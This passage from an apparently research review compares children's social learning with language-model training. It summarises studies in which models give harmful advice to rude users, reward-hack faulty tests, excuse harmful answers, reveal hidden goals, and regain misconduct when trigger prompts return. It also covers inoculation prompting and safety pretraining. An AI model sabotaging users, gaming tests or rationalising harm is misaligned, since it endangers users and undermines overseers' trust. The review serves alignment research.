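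An act made conditional on a cue can still occur when the cue appears. The network that Korbak and colleagues trained had also learned what tends to follow the "bad" marker, so anyone able to insert that marker could probably make the network produce toxic text again.

### Learning about an act without practising it

Because the loss has two parts, another approach is to delete the first and keep the second. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) did this with toxic Reddit posts in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. They left the posts in the text, so the network needed them to predict the harmless sentences that followed, but they did not count the loss on the toxic words.

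Researchers started from a nearly finished network with about a billion weights, trained on data that had been filtered for toxic text. They then trained copies of it on 4 billion more tokens, about 5% of them from Reddit posts that had failed the toxicity filter. The copy trained to predict all the text wrote the most toxic text. The copies that read the toxic words but weren't trained to predict them wrote much less of it, yet their internal states were better for telling toxic comments from harmless ones. Training only on the harmless sentences from those posts did not improve recognition, so the network had learned something from the toxic words.

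In another version, the researchers penalised the network for giving toxic words a high probability. That also worked, but it made the network worse at predicting harmless Reddit posts, perhaps because the penalty pushed it away from the forum's whole style.

Wang and colleagues thus produced a model that is something like a child who understands an attack without having rehearsed it. Acquisition and production merge because of how the loss is usually computed, which developers can change. But they would first have to label the harmful words, and subtly manipulative advice is much harder to label than an insult.

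### Other differences from a child in front of a screen

Emotion affects what people learn from a demonstration. TECFA's *Social Learning Theory (A. Bandura)* lists the observer's level of arousal among the influences on attention, and *Social Cognitive Theory and Media Effects* includes emotional arousal among the effects of media portrayals. Nothing in the next-token loss corresponds to excitement, fear of a scolding or a wish for status. The loss is calculated token by token in the same way for a description of a murder as for a bus timetable. An unexpected word is the closest equivalent to a gripping scene, because it produces a larger loss and a larger update to the weights.

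Emotions and status can still affect a language model as patterns in text. Marks and colleagues mention that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions seemed to get worse when it did. They think such language appears because the network predicts what a person in the Assistant's position would feel. Preliminary experiments in *Story Imprinting* also suggest that a character's social status affects how much the Assistant picks up from that character. This can happen without the network wanting status, because its training text describes high-status characters differently.

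A child usually follows a film from one or two characters' points of view, but a network trains on everyone's lines, including the narrator's. Rigby, Saremi and colleagues (2026) propose in their literature review, *The Storyteller in the Model*, that networks absorb stock roles such as hero and villain this way.

Rigby and colleagues describe a study by Yi and colleagues (2026) in which language models played characters less convincingly the more wicked the characters were. Yi and colleagues attribute this to safety training, while Rigby and colleagues attribute it to the kind characters who dominate human writing. Testing the same models before post-training would help show which explanation is right.

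Unlike children, language models go through a separate stage, post-training, that fixes which of the characters they have learned about they will be. Post-training can change a network's behaviour a great deal. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) reports that networks trained with human feedback put nearly all the probability on a single next word, especially when continuing their own text, and that they predict that text better than ordinary text predictors do. They have become less like predictors of what anyone might write. Rigby and colleagues concede that post-training makes it hard to trace an assistant's behaviour back to the stories in its pretraining data.

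The last difference is that a network doesn't choose its training data, which makes language models easier to study. Aggressive children may choose violent programmes, and delinquents may choose delinquent friends. Researchers can train identical copies of a network on different text, so an earlier taste for violence can't explain the result. No study of television violence has had such control over what its viewers watched for years. *Story Imprinting* also varied how many of its stories showed the insulted adviser giving harmful advice. With 0, 100 and 2,000 such stories, another language model, Kimi-K2.6, gave harmful advice to rude users in 5.0%, 18.6% and 59.9% of conversations respectively.

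That advantage applies only to text the researchers assign. Nobody randomly assigned the science fiction in the pretraining data of existing assistants, so claims about its effects face some of the same difficulties as claims about violent television. The experimental stories are also short and artificial, and misconduct is much more concentrated in them than in ordinary web text.

### Can a text predictor work out motives?

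A network that predicts stories well has to represent what characters want and what their actions lead to, so the two-part sum may make prediction look more mechanical than it is. Marks and colleagues give the example of David, whose ex-colleague Linda asks him to recommend her for a job he has secretly been pursuing. Predicting the kind of reference he will write is hard without representing his ambition.

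*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) tested a simple version of this idea with an imaginary encyclopedia. One type of author believed one set of statements, another believed a different set, and a third believed both, even where they contradicted each other. Each article contained ten statements by a single author, whose type was not labeled. After training a small network on 10,000 articles, Andreas could identify the author's type from the network's internal state partway through an article with 98% accuracy. When he set that state to the average for the first type, the network wrote only that type's statements 89% of the time. The network had learned to infer the author's type, and this inference affected what it wrote next.

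Real authors are much more complicated, and Andreas acknowledges that real language models infer authors' beliefs and goals less cleanly. But even a rough inference can influence what a model writes.

Marks and colleagues apply the idea to the Assistant. They think training on a reply makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. Suppose a network initially assigns a 10% probability to the clerk being unscrupulous, and that unscrupulous clerks falsify accounts 55% of the time and honest ones 5% of the time. The overall probability of fraud is then 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.1, as in the earlier example. If she falsifies the accounts, the probability that she is unscrupulous rises to 0.055/0.1, or 55%, which makes it more likely that she will also lie to the auditor.

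The reason for an act changes this inference. If the auditor asked the clerk for false entries to test a new detection system, an honest clerk would make them too, so the probability that she is unscrupulous stays near 10%. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying. Experiments with faulty computer code fit this account. Training a network to write such code can make it misbehave more widely, but explicitly requesting the code can prevent this.

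A network can also infer a character from very little text. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal, the model went on to give its goal as making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged that goal. The example shows that the network could produce this character when given the opening words, but not that the Assistant would choose the role without them.

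Learning what happens to wrongdoers is not enough to restrain the Assistant. A network may predict that fraud leads to dismissal, but that prediction can deter only a character who minds being dismissed. Post-training might produce such a character, or one who avoids fraud for better reasons.

Some results in *Story Imprinting* are hard to explain with the character account. The stories were in the third person, about humans, and gave no direct evidence about what the Assistant is like. Yet the Assistant picked up arbitrary quirks from them, such as talking about bees after a user told it not to do something, which hardly belongs to any recognisable type of person. The researchers suggest that when the network's internal state in a conversation is similar enough to its state at the corresponding moment in a story, it does what the character did next. Matching states in this way could transfer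 one habit alone, whereas inferring a character should also bring along other traits of that type of person.

### Predictions about punishment, warnings and resemblance

If the direct loss on the act matters most, punishing the culprit at the end of a story should make little difference. An Assistant trained on stories of clerks who commit fraud and lose their jobs should misbehave about as often as one trained on the same stories with promotions instead. If it misbehaves clearly less often, that would suggest that the network uses the outcome to represent the act or the person who commits it. This difference should be larger in bigger networks if the trend Wu and colleagues found continues.

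Moving a sentence that condemns misconduct from the end of a story to the beginning should make the Assistant less likely to misbehave in ordinary conversations, which contain no such sentence. But if the network has learned to expect misconduct after a warning, a user who opens a conversation with a similar warning could get more misconduct.

The Assistant should also copy more from demonstrators who resemble it, such as polite and knowledgeable advisers, than from rude or unhelpful ones. In social learning theory, a demonstrator's characteristics affect people partly by attracting their attention, but a network trains on the lines of both kinds of character. Resemblance would have to affect a network through the character it infers or the similarity of its internal states. The preference should therefore change as soon as a prompt gives the network a different role, so that an Assistant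 told to be sarcastic starts to copy sarcastic characters instead.

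## Fine-tuning experiments: whose misconduct language models copy

*Story Imprinting* first tests whether a human character's misconduct can spread to the Assistant at all, then whether the Assistant copies more from characters who resemble it.

The researchers had a language model write the stories in two steps. It first wrote a dialogue in which one person helps another with an everyday task, such as planning a trip. It then added narration that did not comment on anyone's actions or thoughts. In the sabotage stories, the helper stays friendly after an insult but starts giving subtly harmful advice. The benign stories contain no insults or bad advice.

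The researchers tested the trained GPT-4.1 in 720 conversations with polite users and 720 with rude users, all played by another language model. The conversations covered new topics, such as insulin doses and a circuit breaker that keeps tripping. The instructions given to the simulated user did not mention sabotage. When 100 of the 6,000 training stories were about sabotage, GPT-4.1 gave rude users harmful advice 16% of the time, compared with 0.9% when all the stories were benign. In 9.1% of conversations, the advice was confident and severely harmful.

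Some of the 16% may not be sabotage, because rude users sometimes rejected safe advice and the Assistant may simply have given in. The researchers therefore ran a second test with fixed messages, in which the insult had nothing to do with the advice. In one scenario, the user mentions an eight-month-old son and later asks whether to stir banana or honey into his oatmeal. Honey can give infants botulism. The version trained on 100 sabotage stories almost never recommended the dangerous option, while the version trained on 2,000 recommended it to rude users in 8.4% to 64.4% of replies, depending on the scenario.

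There is therefore strong evidence that the Assistant copied sabotage when a third of the stories contained it. The 100 stories clearly had an effect too, but part of it may have been the Assistant's greater readiness to give in.

### A preference shown only in body language

Stories can also pass on an attitude that no character states. In another experiment, the helpers in the stories gave equally good advice about spreadsheets and emotional troubles, but the narration hinted that they enjoyed one topic and disliked the other. For example, a helper's fingers might pause over the keyboard when someone mentioned a spreadsheet. Two language models checked the stories, and the researchers removed any in which the narrator stated a preference.

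They then asked Kimi-K2.6 which of two tasks it would rather do. It chose the spreadsheet task 66% of the time after stories whose helpers seemed to like spreadsheets, 43% after neutral stories and 16% after stories whose helpers seemed to dislike them. The preference also spread to tasks that were not in the stories, such as solving logic puzzles instead of recommending comforting films or books.

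No helper had chosen between tasks, so the Assistant could not have copied a choice. It seems to have learned a motive without a technique or an excuse. But the test measured only stated preferences, and the researchers did not check whether the Assistant did worse work on tasks it had learned to avoid.

### Helpful and dismissive characters

To find out which character a model copies, the researchers gave two kinds of adviser different harmless quirks. They trained Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 stories with a helpful, polite adviser and 4,000 with a dismissive one. In half of each set, somebody tells the adviser not to do something. The helpful adviser then starts talking about bees, and the dismissive one about crows. Few assistants would bring up bees at that point for any other reason, so the quirk shows which character the Assistant copied. The researchers also trained models with the animals swapped,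 in case one animal was easier to learn.

When a user told the Assistant not to do something, it showed the helpful character's quirk about 50% of the time and the dismissive character's quirk about 10% of the time. Helpful advisers also had more influence than sarcastic advisers, secret saboteurs, and peers who both asked and answered questions. The gap was smallest, about 30% versus 20%, when the other character was a polite person asking for help.

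Characters like these differ in many ways at once, so another experiment varied only the helper's university. Each story mentioned objects such as a mug or diploma from that university, and the researchers filled in its name last. After training, GPT-4.1 showed the quirk of helpers from elite universities 49.6% of the time and the quirk of helpers from other universities 21.7% of the time. Attention can't easily explain the difference, since the network trained on both kinds of story. The researchers suggest that the network represents the Assistant as more like a graduate of Yale than of Middle Tennessee State.

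These rivals had quirks about animals or ways of speaking, and the culprits in the sabotage stories were all helpful until someone insulted them. No experiment in the paper has a helpful and a dismissive character commit different kinds of harm in the same dataset. If the pattern holds for misconduct, a respected adviser who takes revenge on a rude client would be a more influential example than an obvious villain. Television violence researchers had the same worry about attractive perpetrators.

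Ordinary training data would also dilute such stories. When the researchers mixed the rival stories with text resembling pretraining data, a network without post-training picked up the quirks much less.

### A different role brings out the other trait

The Assistant seldom talked about crows, but the network had still learned to do so. When the researchers gave the same trained models a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) to make the Assistant dismissive, the dismissive character's quirk appeared more often than the helpful one's. The prompt didn't mention crows, so the quirk must already have been in the weights.

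The network seems to have learned to associate helpful characters with bees and dismissive characters with crows. The animal that appears depends on the kind of character the text so far suggests. In another experiment, the rival was sarcastic, gave lists and ended replies in French. The rival's quirk generally became more common as the researchers added these features to the system prompt one by one. The effect was less clear for some roles. Prompts to act as a saboteur or a peer mostly suppressed the helpful character's quirk.

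This resembles acquisition without performance. A test of the ordinary Assistant can miss a trait that a system prompt brings out, much as observing Bandura's children in free play missed behavior they could reproduce when offered a sticker.

However, the system prompt changes which character is acting, rather than giving the same character a reason to act, as the sticker did for the child. There is no sign that the helpful Assistant wanted to talk about crows but held back.

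### Insecure code marked "do not use"

Condemning an act in the training text may do little to stop a model from learning it. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small model with about three billion weights, on several kinds of text about insecure code, each mixed with clean code. Enkhbayar then had the model write ordinary functions, such as database queries and logins.

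| Text added to the training data | Outputs with insecure code |
|---|---|
| None (no fine-tuning) | 16.7% |
| Insecure code presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Insecure code marked as bad, with warnings not to use it | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of security flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| Passing references, such as hacking in fiction | 23.3% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |

The marked examples clearly taught the model to write insecure code. Enkhbayar concludes that the warnings gave essentially no protection, because the difference between 83.3% and 76.7% was not statistically significant. But a non-significant difference does not show that two rates are equal. All six percentages correspond to whole-number counts out of 30, so there may have been only 30 outputs per condition. If so, the results are compatible with any effect of the warnings from a 27-percentage-point decrease to a 13-point increase.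 The rise from 16.7% to 33.3% after prose descriptions could also be due to chance.

The model trained on marked examples included the warning in all its outputs, so it supplied its own cue for insecure code. This may explain why putting the warning first did not help. In the experiment by Korbak and colleagues, by contrast, the researchers put the "good" marker in the prompt themselves.

Insecure code also counts the same whether or not it says "do not use", although a programmer is safer with the warning. Larger models may interpret warnings better, but Enkhbayar tested the effect of warnings only on this small model.

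### The same code, requested for a class

A stated purpose can make more difference than a warning. In 2025, Betley and others found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code without telling the user can make it misbehave far beyond coding (recounted in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Such models praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

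They also trained models on a control dataset with the same code, but in which the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. These models did not become broadly misaligned. Since the replies were identical, the difference must have come from the requests. The researchers suggested that a legitimate request explains the code without any bad intention. Similarly, an auditor's request could explain a clerk's false entries.

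Dubiński and colleagues repeated this experiment with GPT-4.1 and found almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code. But when they put the same questions inside a message about preparing materials for a class, which said the request was for legitimate purposes only, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording. GPT-4o, trained on the same educational data, showed hardly any effect (0.3%).

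So the legitimate purpose had left some misconduct in GPT-4.1 and had partly tied the misconduct to requests that mention such a purpose.

Mixing bad examples with good ones can hide misconduct in a similar way. The researchers trained GPT-4o on a mix of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned, but 25% were when a system prompt told it to format its answers like code.

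### Inoculation prompting

Developers can use this effect deliberately. In inoculation prompting, they train the model on examples with an added instruction to produce the bad behaviour, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. Two teams published papers on the method in October 2025.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. They then trained it on insecure code with a prompt that called it a malicious, evil assistant. The prompt nearly eliminated the broad misalignment, although the model still wrote insecure code.

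Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested smaller models on four problems in *Inoculation Prompting*. For one, they trained a model on programs that passed the one test shown but did not solve the task. When the training prompts included an instruction to write such programs, the model later cheated less and wrote correct programs more often than a version trained without the instruction. The method also reduced flattery, abusive replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

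Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the bad behaviour less surprising. If a prompt already makes a Spanish answer likely, training can achieve a low loss without making the model speak Spanish everywhere. Irrelevant instructions should then have little effect, and both teams found that they worked much worse. Wichers and colleagues also found that instructions that produced more bad behaviour before training usually protected the model better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, none of the instructions made the model cheat before training, yet they still protected it. This result doesn't fit the explanation well, though an instruction might make cheating more likely without making it common enough to observe.

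Small changes in wording can matter a lot. Telling a model to "behave as if" a user's solution was correct reduced flattery, but changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective.

The instruction can also become a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset containing 90 answers that fit Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when the question used the format of those examples. They then trained ten copies with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Inoculation failed in one copy, and most of the others almost never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt. When the training instruction was restored, the nine successful copies claimed to be Hitler nearly every time. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought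 the claim back, so the prompt's wording seems to have mattered as well as its meaning.

The problem is smaller when a model trains on its own answers, which is closer to reinforcement learning. After GPT-4.1 trained on its own deliberately false trivia answers, the original instruction made it give misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Opposite or merely similar instructions no longer had any visible effect when the model had trained on its own answers.

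### Moving the explanation into midtraining

Inoculation prompting requires developers to control the prompts used in later training. It would be more convenient to explain the bad behaviour beforehand, in midtraining documents, so that the explanation still worked when someone else trained the model.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried this with Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as a useful way to expose those flaws. They then used reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems whose faulty tests let the model earn rewards by cheating.

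After training on the documents, the model described reward hacking more favourably, even when challenged, and judged its own cheating less harshly. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. Misalignment scores in separate training runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 without them. By contrast, an inoculation prompt during reinforcement learning kept misalignment close to the level of models that had not learned to cheat.

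Other documents did affect later learning. After a model was trained on documents that described reward hackers as judging actions by their consequences, learning to cheat made it judge actions that way more often in its answers to moral questions. Jose and Stastny suspect that creating a new association is easier than breaking an old one, such as a link formed in pretraining between cheating and bad character. They acknowledge that more documents might have broken that link.

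O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, had more success by inventing a new token. They midtrained a 120-billion-weight model on documents explaining that AI systems may behave badly in a "quarantine" mode, marked by that token, but behave well outside it. They then fine-tuned the model on dangerous financial, medical and sports advice, with the token in the system prompt. When they removed the token, the model gave such advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% without the documents. On broader tests, the documents reduced misalignment from 41% to 17%. Documents about other kinds of misconduct also helped.

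The use of a cue in the prompt may explain why the results differed. O'Brien and colleagues included a cue during the harmful training and removed it afterwards, whereas Jose and Stastny used the documents alone. With a cue, the network can learn to limit the misconduct to prompts that contain it. However, the models and training methods also differed between the experiments.

The new token did not outperform ordinary inoculation prompting, and the results did not replicate reliably in models with 30 billion and 550 billion weights. Even without the token, prompts similar to those used in the harmful training brought back some of the misconduct.

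### Excuses in people and in language models

A stated reason for bad behaviour during training can make a language model's later misconduct less common. In people, an excuse seems to make misconduct more likely by removing a restraint, as in Bandura's 1975 shock experiment and Agnew's study of teenagers.

The contrast is smaller than it looks, because the studies measure different things. The human studies test whether an excuse makes harmful acts more likely, while the inoculation studies mainly test whether learning one bad behaviour leads to others once the stated reason is gone. The inoculated model still wrote insecure code, and restoring the reason could bring back wider misconduct. In that respect it behaves somewhat like a person who breaks a rule only when they have an excuse.

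Some of the stated reasons are also not excuses. Writing insecure code for a security class can be legitimate, and telling a model that it is evil doesn't excuse anything. Researchers could make a closer comparison by training models on stories in which a character makes an excuse before doing harm, and on the same stories without the excuse.

Language models can also produce their own excuses. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to follow written rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm. They then used reinforcement learning to reward answers to harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. After 60 steps of this training, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of new disguised requests and the rule-trained models to 60%. After 120 steps, their rates were about equal.

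The rule-trained models made excuses in their written reasoning before 92% of their harmful answers. They argued that their rules did not apply, for example because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did this before only 34% of its harmful answers and often treated the request as an ordinary calculation.

The pattern fits Sykes and Matza's view that people need excuses for breaking rules they accept. But a model trained on explicit rules has more rules to argue about, and the reasoning before an answer may not have caused that answer. The training rewarded harmful answers whatever the reasoning, so it could also have strengthened excuses that happened to come before them.

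### Punished and unpunished wrongdoers

A search found no experiments that trained language models on stories differing only in whether the wrongdoer is punished. The insecure-code experiment varied condemnation rather than punishment, and its warnings accompanied bad code without showing what happened to anyone who used it. The sabotage stories had neutral narration and did not compare different consequences for the helper.

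The two-step method in *Story Imprinting* would make such a test fairly easy. Researchers could keep each sabotage dialogue the same and write three endings, in which the helper loses a job, gets promoted or faces no consequences. A dataset with 2,000 sabotage stories would be a better starting point than one with 100. With only 100, GPT-4.1 almost never recommended the dangerous option in the fixed-message test, so punishment could hardly have lowered the rate.

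If the Assistant sabotaged less after the punished version, the researchers would still need to test whether it had learned less or was only showing less of what it had learned. They could add a system prompt that describes a character more like the punished helper but doesn't mention sabotage. If the difference between the versions disappeared, as it did when Bandura offered his stickers, the punishment probably affected what the Assistant did more than what it learned.

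## Training on large document sets: misbehaving AI and rewritten harmful text

Fine-tuning on a few thousand stories can change an existing network, but pretraining text runs to hundreds of billions of tokens, and any one kind of story makes up a tiny part of it. To test whether such stories still have an effect at that scale, researchers have to train several networks from scratch, changing only part of the text each time, which is expensive. Each of the four networks that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip.

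They wanted to test the kind of explanation Anthropic gave for Claude's blackmail, that a network misbehaves because it learned from its training text to predict that AI misbehaves. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

### Four networks with different reading about AI

The first network trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers used a blocklist to remove most writing about AI, along with unflattering descriptions of intelligent non-human characters such as HAL 9000. This removed 9.3% of the pretraining text, and they repeated other pages to replace it.

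The third and fourth networks trained on ordinary web text mixed with about 1% synthetic documents, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice. The AI misbehaves in the third network's documents and behaves well in the fourth's. Other language models wrote nearly 15 million of these documents in the style of news articles, lectures, research papers and film plots. The documents include the AI's reasons for rejecting the other option.

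The test had 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions drawn from articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety. The researchers held back the other 1,503 questions, which were based on a textbook, to check whether the effects carried over to new situations. The table gives the share of questions on which each network chose the misaligned action before post-training.

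| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, and it carried over fully to the textbook questions. The documents about misbehaving AI raised the rate of misbehavior by six points on the questions they were based on and not at all on the others. Random guessing would give 50%, so a score of 51% doesn't show that the network preferred to misbehave.

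Removing writing about AI also helped, which suggests that ordinary web text does some harm. But the blocklist removed neutral and favourable writing about AI as well as stories about evil machines, so the comparison can't show that those stories caused the harm.

The result may be lopsided because web text already depicts many AI systems that misbehave and few that resist temptation. The added documents often show an AI considering the harmful action and deciding against it, much as a recovery story shows someone who considers suicide and finds another way. Tice and colleagues point out that the network trained on filtered text had been given almost no examples of such decisions.

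### What survived post-training

All four networks then went through the same post-training, which included about 150,000 example conversations about safety. A difference remained afterward between the network trained on documents about well-behaved AI and the one trained on ordinary text. When a system prompt instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the first chose the misaligned action on 9% of the article questions and the second on 34%.

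The network trained on documents about misbehaving AI ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text, which counts against the simple theory that networks copy the behavior they read about. Tice and colleagues suggest that a network that has learned to represent bad conduct clearly may be easier to train to avoid it.

Post-training also made the best network slightly worse. It may have taught little that was relevant to the test, because the safety conversations dealt mainly with users who want toxic text or dangerous information, while the test was about deception and power-seeking by the AI itself.

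Training on the documents lowered the networks' average score across seven ability tests by two to four percentage points. The researchers trained each version only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs.

### OpenAI's larger model and more realistic tests

In March 2026, OpenAI reported an experiment that used the same documents to train copies of a network about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI (about 340 million tokens), a second trained on as many about misbehaving AI, and a third skipped this step. All three then learned to reason, first from examples and then by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and factual questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it could not hide or strengthen the effect of the documents.

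The three networks ranked as expected on the multiple-choice questions from the earlier study. The one trained on documents about well-behaved AI did best, and the one trained on documents about misbehaving AI did worst. The gaps were smaller than in that study, and smaller still on the textbook questions.

The researchers also gave the networks seven tests closer to ordinary conversation. One continued real ChatGPT conversations that tended to produce deception, and another checked whether replies followed OpenAI's written rules of conduct. The two networks with extra documents scored about the same on five of the seven. The network with documents about well-behaved AI did better on a blackmail scenario, while the one with documents about misbehaving AI did better on difficult dilemmas that called for concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the third network on all seven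 tests.

In the agent tests, the networks could secretly break rules or cheat on programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. The three networks' average scores did not differ significantly. The network trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored best on a test of falsifying logs and worst on a test of checking long documents.

The researchers have no firm explanation for why documents about misbehaviour sometimes led to better conduct. They suggest that documents about either kind of AI make the issue more salient to the network, so that it learns good conduct faster in later training. The earlier post-training result fits this idea. The documents might also have made the networks better at detecting tests, which would raise their scores without improving their conduct elsewhere. Chance is a third possibility, because the researchers ran many tests but did only one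 training run for each set of documents.

### Why the effect may have faded

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. They found the same order on the questions they shared. Tice and colleagues did not test realistic conversations or agent tasks, which their models were too weak to handle, and the effect might have faded there too.

The amount of text is not an obvious explanation. OpenAI acknowledges that 340 million tokens may be too few, but Tice and colleagues also tested a network that received only 500 million tokens of documents, at the end of training. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a network that received about ten times as many tokens throughout training. However, this shows only that a small amount is enough on questions close to the documents.

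*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) makes it easier to separate the effects of scale from those of reinforcement learning. The researchers invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter of fair rules, and another described clerks who pick the cheapest crew. After midtraining on one set, each network trained on 8,192 example assignments in which both motives led to the same choice. The researchers then tested the networks on cases in which following the charter and minimizing the price led to different choices.

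A network with 110 billion weights followed the charter 90% of the time after training on documents about clerks who followed it, and picked the cheapest crew 92% of the time after training on documents about clerks who did that instead. Training on documents can therefore steer a fairly large network, and scale alone seems unlikely to explain OpenAI's result.

The effect was fragile, though. When the researchers changed 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, to favour the cheapest crew, the network followed the charter only 13% of the time. It retained its knowledge of the charter and still endorsed it in conversation about as often as before, so a test made up only of questions about its values would have missed the change.

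Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In a network with 26 billion weights, the charter documents increased how often the network followed the charter by 34 percentage points when the later training used examples, but by only 8 points when it used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the network reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheaper crew anyway. This makes reasoning training a plausible cause of the fading that OpenAI saw. But Baines and colleagues mostly trained one network per condition, and their fictional charter has little to do with deception or sabotage.

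The missing safety training may matter as well. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, left harmful web pages in the training text and inserted short comments in the Assistant's voice, each judging the preceding passage against a written set of principles. The comments made up only about half a percent of the training text, but they made the finished networks follow the principles more closely and resist harmful requests better. These benefits shrank when the post-training conversations were written in a different voice from the comments, which suggests that the network had to learn that the commentator and the Assistant were the same character.

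OpenAI's reasoning training provided no such link, so the network may have learned how a good AI behaves in a story without learning that it was supposed to be that AI. Researchers could test this fairly easily by repeating the experiment with safety conversations written to match the documents.

The comments also suggest that condemnation can work when it comes after the act. The network's conduct improved even though it was still trained to predict the harmful passages that preceded the comments. By contrast, warnings attached to insecure code did little to stop a small model from writing it. A likely reason for the difference is that the network could learn something about the Assistant from the comments, whereas a warning from an unnamed narrator is only about the code.

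### Rewriting harmful pages

*Safety Pretraining* covers harmful text of all kinds, not only stories about AI. Maini and colleagues first scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). They trained a small, fast classifier on about 10,000 judgements that a large language model had made on an initial sample, and they had a second language model score the pages separately. They kept the higher of the two scores for each page, which catches more harmful pages but also flags more harmless ones.

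For pages that scored 1 to 3, they had a language model rewrite the text as, for example, a podcast or a classroom lesson. They instructed the model to write sentences that would be safe even when read alone. One original page showed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with a caption and an invitation to comment. In the rewrite, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that lynching was a painful part of American history, connected to racism. The rewritten collection came to about 100 billion tokens.

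The researchers converted pages with scores of 4 and 5 into dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely refuses, explains why and sometimes suggests an alternative. They often replaced "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as student and teacher. They also had a language model turn the dialogues into essays on why the requested acts are wrong, and called these essays moral education.

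Finally, they inserted the warning tags described earlier at about 5% of positions in harmful text that they had not rewritten. They also added the software that steers the network away from the tags as it writes.

Ordinary safety training made all versions of the network look almost perfect. The researchers therefore trained them further on school mathematics, which often weakens safety training even though it contains nothing harmful. Then they measured how often each network complied with harmful requests:

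| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Unedited web text | 38.8% |
| Safest pages only | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus tags and filtering during writing | 8.4% |

### How much of the improvement came from rewriting

The whole set of steps lowered the rate by 30.4 percentage points compared with unedited text. The network trained with rewritten pages had a rate 5.2 points lower than the one trained on unedited text, about a sixth of the total reduction. Rewriting the harmful pages lowered the rate by 10.2 points compared with deleting them, which is the relevant comparison for a developer choosing between the two.

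The moral-education essays are also rewritten harmful text, and they lowered the rate by a further 5.1 points. If they count as recontextualizing, then recontextualizing accounts for about a third of the total reduction. By the paper's own figures, the refusal dialogues lowered the rate more than moral education did (8.5 points), and the tags and filtering together lowered it more still (11.6 points), although the paper describes moral education as the step with the largest gain.

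These shares are rough. The researchers added the steps in one fixed order, and rewriting might have helped less if the network had already trained on refusals. They also did not train a network on the same amount of rewritten *harmless* text, so part of the gain could come from additional clear, well-organised prose rather than from the explanations of harm.

Training only on the safest pages made the network more willing to help with harm. Maini and colleagues think that a network that has never read about harm can't learn to recognise a harmful request. This doesn't necessarily contradict the benefit that Tice and colleagues found from removing writing about AI, because the two tests measured different things. A network needs some knowledge of crime to notice that a user is planning one, but it doesn't need examples of AI systems betraying their developers to avoid doing so itself. It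 might even copy such examples.

The scores in the table also measure whether a network helps a user who asks for something harmful. They do not measure misconduct that nobody requested, so rewriting could improve them without making the Assistant less likely to deceive anyone unprompted.

### When to introduce the rewritten text

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it helps language models to start with safe text, much as children usually learn to read before they study massacres. The researchers trained four networks with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. Three received the rewritten pages, refusals and tags from the earlier study, one from the start, one after 20% of training and one after 60%. The latter two trained only on safe pages until then, and the fourth network trained on safe pages throughout.

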